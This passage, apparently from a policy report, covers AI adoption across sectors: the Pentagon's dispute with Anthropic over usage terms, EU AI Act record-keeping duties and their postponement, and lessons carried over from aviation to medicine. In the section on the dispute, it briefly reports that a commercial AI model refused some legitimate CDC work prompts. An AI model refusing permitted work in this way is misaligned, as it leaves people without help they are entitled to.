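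Money is a better explanation for finance, where firms can afford the technology and profit from it quickly. Rivalry explains much of the military's hurry. Staff shortages explain less than one might expect, because they create demand for AI but someone still has to approve it. In the state court survey, 68% of respondents reported shortages, four times the share whose courts used generative AI. Corrigan and colleagues describe a similar strain on the 14,000 US air traffic controllers, who handle more than 45,000 flights a day. Yet the FAA began with a planning tool and left people to keep aircraft apart.

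There are too few sectors and too many possible causes to separate these explanations properly. The data do show that a good record alone won't make a sector go first, so a government that wanted sectors with good records to go first would have to impose that order.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

AI developers can try to hold a sector back through their terms of use, and Anthropic has tested how well this works. In February 2026 its Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). As the sole supplier, Anthropic should have been in the strongest position of any developer to impose conditions on a sector.

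Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and in January Hegseth required a similar clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, threatening either to label it a supply chain risk or to use a wartime production law to compel it to provide the service. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and is largely undisputed.

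Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that by May 1, eight other companies had agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic's refusal changed the military's suppliers but did not stop the military from adopting AI.

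The terms were weak even while in force. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them through the software nor directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government version kept risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. If a unit had broken the terms, the company might never have found out. The terms also did not rule out software that recommends targets to a person, so they would not have kept Claude out of Maven.

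Limits built into a model are harder to ignore. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts the agency needed for legitimate work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Refusals let a developer block uses it cannot see, but they will also block some people who should get help.

The courts have since disagreed about the government's response. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a supply chain designation under a different law. The majority held that it was the defense secretary's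 job to weigh the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases.

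One argument in the case bears on auditing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability justified excluding Anthropic, it would equally justify excluding the companies that replaced it.

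The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, objects that a supplier should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". It has a point, since voters didn't choose Anthropic and can't remove it. But a legislature could adopt the same limits and require logs that show whether the military obeys them, which no developer can do alone. One company's refusal lasts only until the customer can switch suppliers, and in this case the customer had new contracts within about two months.

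### The EU's calendar for records

The European Union's AI Act is the leading attempt to require AI records across sectors. It applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU even if they are based elsewhere, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which a company can recognize in two ways.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice. The entry on justice includes AI that helps a judge research facts and law or apply the law to a case, but not software that only does office work. An AI system is also high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess it as a product, as with many medical devices, or if it is a safety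 component of such a product. A European version of Doctronic's service would probably fall into this second group.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search a crowd for a wanted person's face. Those logs must show when each search took place, which database it used, what input led to a match and who checked the result. For other uses, the log need only record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. A court's drafting tool could therefore meet the logging duty without recording what the judge changed.

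Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* gives the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Six months would have been enough for the metformin case, in which the harm appeared after two months. It would be too short for a missed cancer that takes two years to show, or for convictions like those of the British branch managers, which took more than a decade to overturn. Banks must keep their AI logs with the records that financial law already requires. EU law requires high-frequency traders to keep order records for five years, so lawmakers have accepted much longer periods where they expected disputes.

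These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Use of AI | Treatment under the AI Act | Start of the record-keeping duties |
|---|---|---|
| Courts, police, benefits, hiring, credit scoring | High-risk, with some exceptions for minor tasks | December 2, 2027, but August 2, 2030 for unchanged systems that public authorities already use |
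| Medical devices that need outside assessment | High-risk, though the Commission can limit duties that overlap with device law | August 2, 2028 |
| Civil aviation | Aviation law applies, and new rules must take the Act's requirements into account | No fixed date |
| Share trading | Not on the high-risk list | None |
| Purely military uses | Excluded | None |

This calendar sets when duties begin, but it doesn't stop a sector from using AI before its date. A company that has sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. That gives the company a reason not to fix errors that would require a significant change. A police force could use its existing software until August 2030 before the duties applied, two years after they start for a new medical device.

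Supporters of AI records often cite aviation, so its treatment under the Act is odd. For industrial machinery, which also has its own law, the Commission must write rules by August 2028 that reflect the Act's requirements on logging, keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. The corresponding clause for aviation mentions only the section that contains the logging requirement, and sets no deadline. EASA asks for more in its own guidance, so the gap may matter little in practice.

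The military exclusion matters more. It covers systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If an army lends a system to the police, the Act applies to the police use. The same software could then have a log that a civilian regulator may read when the police use it, but no such log when the army does.

### Countries that rely on sector rules

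The United States and Britain have mostly left AI to existing sector regulators. A strong regulator can act quickly, as NHTSA did with its crash-reporting order, but this approach leaves gaps where no regulator is clearly responsible, as with medical advice from general chatbots.

Other countries have similar gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind most chatbots, in the EU and 19 other places that host no leading developer. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than the technology, and almost none of the bodies set up to test AI could act on what they found. Duties to report serious incidents mostly used channels from older laws, so they applied only to the organizations those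 laws already covered.

The EU's approach has the opposite weakness. It covers many sectors on paper, but it has had to wait for standards that suit all of them. A government could combine the two by giving every sector the same basic reporting duty and letting each regulator add its own details. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended something close to this in 2024, after commenters asked for rules tailored to each sector. NTIA also suggested national registries of high-risk AI uses, incidents and audits, which could let a hospital learn that a model it was about to buy had already failed in a welfare office.

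### What has carried over from aviation

A registry of this kind is useful only if one sector's experience helps another. Medicine has been borrowing from aviation for decades, which gives some evidence on whether it does.

The surgical safety checklist is the best-known example of a practice borrowed from another sector. In 2009 researchers reported that after eight hospitals around the world adopted a World Health Organization checklist, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario then encouraged its hospitals to use such checklists. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals and found that the death rate had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which may have been chance. One possible reason is that staff didn't fully complete the checklists. At an American children's hospital, records showed that staff had completed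 the checklist every time, but observers who watched 142 operations never saw them complete every item.

Training seems to have carried over between sectors better than paperwork. The US Department of Veterans Affairs taught surgical teams the methods airlines use to get crews to challenge one another. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that annual surgical deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals with training and by 7% at 34 still waiting for it. The department didn't assign hospitals at random, so other differences between them may have contributed.

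Investigators' methods can also move between sectors. The NTSB, for example, reconstructed the Uber crash in Arizona from the car's data. But it has less influence over carmakers, and it doesn't have the working relationship with them that it has with aircraft manufacturers and the FAA. In 2017 it asked six carmakers to prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems in conditions the systems weren't designed for. By early 2020, all but Tesla had replied.

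Incident reporting systems have also carried over to AI, though often without their most useful part, the reporting of near misses. Schwab and colleagues found that AI incident rules in many jurisdictions don't require it, and they cite earlier research that found the same gap in the EU's rules and California's law on advanced AI. The rules also have no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report, such as omissions by the same AI scribe at many hospitals.

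### What has to be learned again

Error rates carry over badly even within one sector. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested a neural network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time on new scans from the two hospital systems it was trained on, but 82% of the time on scans from a third. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the original hospitals, and the network could identify which hospital a scan came from, so a scan's origin could help it predict pneumonia there but not elsewhere.

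A system's warnings can also become less reliable in a new setting, even if it detects problems just as well. Suppose an AI catches 90% of the files that contain a serious problem and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If one file in five has a problem, about 82% of its warnings are correct. If only one in a hundred has a problem, about 15% of its warnings are correct. A hospital that treats very sick patients might find the warnings valuable, but in a welfare office with little fraud, most of the people flagged would be innocent.

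Sectors also accept different risks. A regulator may approve a drug that seriously harms one patient in a thousand if it saves many more, but no regulator would certify an airliner part that caused a crash once in a thousand flights. Criminal courts are supposed to let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent, so a tool that produced as many wrongful convictions as wrongful acquittals would not meet their standard. These standards come from law and politics, so a sector cannot get them from another field's experience with AI.

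Sectors also differ in whether they face opponents. An enemy will learn what a targeting model misses, and a trader may place false orders to mislead another firm's program, while a storm doesn't adapt to an aircraft's software. A system that has been safe for years among cooperative users has not been tested against people who want it to fail. Military and financial experience with such opponents could help other sectors, if the people who have it were free to share it.

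### The habits of early adopters

The first sectors to adopt AI may also pass on bad habits. One obvious route is through suppliers, because a company that has agreed to fewer limits for one large customer will find it harder to refuse the next. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the government's purchasing agency to offer its government model to all three branches, including the courts. Palantir, which built Maven, also supplies the main data platform for England's health service. Axios reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems before the dispute with Anthropic came to a head.

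The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) warns that flexible rules on AI use erode human judgment in ways that are hard to notice and harder to reverse. The warning is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that military secrecy made a court or hospital more secretive. Judges kept their drafts private long before AI, and hospitals have their own reasons to delete recordings. Secrecy is more likely to persist where it already exists than to spread from one sector to another.

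Nominal human sign-off spreads more easily because it takes little effort and looks responsible. The Pentagon, the FAA, the courts and Utah all rely on a person to approve what an AI recommends, but few of them have published evidence of how often that person catches a mistake. The surgical checklist shows how a safeguard can become a formality while the records still show perfect compliance.

Utah's pilots may already be setting a pattern. Doctors fully review Nolla's acne prescriptions for far fewer patients than Doctronic's contract required for its renewals. The lower risk of the acne drugs may justify less review, but Doctronic's results can't, because they come from a different AI that renews different drugs.
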